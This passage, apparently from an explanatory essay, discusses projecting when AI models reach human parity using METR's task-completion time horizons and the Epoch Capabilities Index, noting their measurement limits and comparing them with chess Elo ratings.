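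Later evidence fits the faster trends better. A projection from Opus 4.5 reaches 16 hours in April 2026 at the fast rate and in October at the slow rate. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting the projection from the corrected, lower horizon would put that result even further ahead of both trends. However, this is only one model, and METR could give only a lower bound.

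METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. More than three of the five doublings between 320 minutes and a month lie beyond that limit, so nobody can yet check most of the projection. Elo ratings avoid this problem because a new program can always play an older one. To measure longer time horizons, METR needs longer tasks and reliable estimates of how long skilled humans take to do them.

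Newer figures have not settled the question. METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider it robust. METR also says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure models late or skip them. The best model on the chart is therefore not always the best available, and a few missing releases could make progress look slower than it is.

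Even if the projected date for a one-month horizon is accurate, a model with that horizon would not yet match skilled people. It would still fail half of month-long tasks, and skilled people can do projects that take much longer. One month is a convenient target, and choosing two months instead would move the projected date back by one doubling, which is about three months at the fast rate and six and a half months at the slow one.

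### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, looks more like an Elo rating. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI uses the results to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, much as an Elo list estimates strength from wins and losses. As with Elo, the zero point is set by convention.

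Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Unlike the time horizon, the index still gives usable scores for the newest models.

Projecting a parity date requires both the yearly gain and a human score on the same scale. People could take the same benchmarks, but someone would have to choose which people. A mathematician and a programmer would do well on different tests, and a team of specialists could beat either of them. In chess, the standard could be the strongest player's rating. For general AI systems, changing the human standard by 15 points would move the parity date by about a year.

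Here too, the projection depends on the period used to fit the trend. Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier gain of about 8 points a year. If the strongest humans were, hypothetically, 30 points ahead, models would catch up in two years at the recent rate and in almost four at the earlier one.
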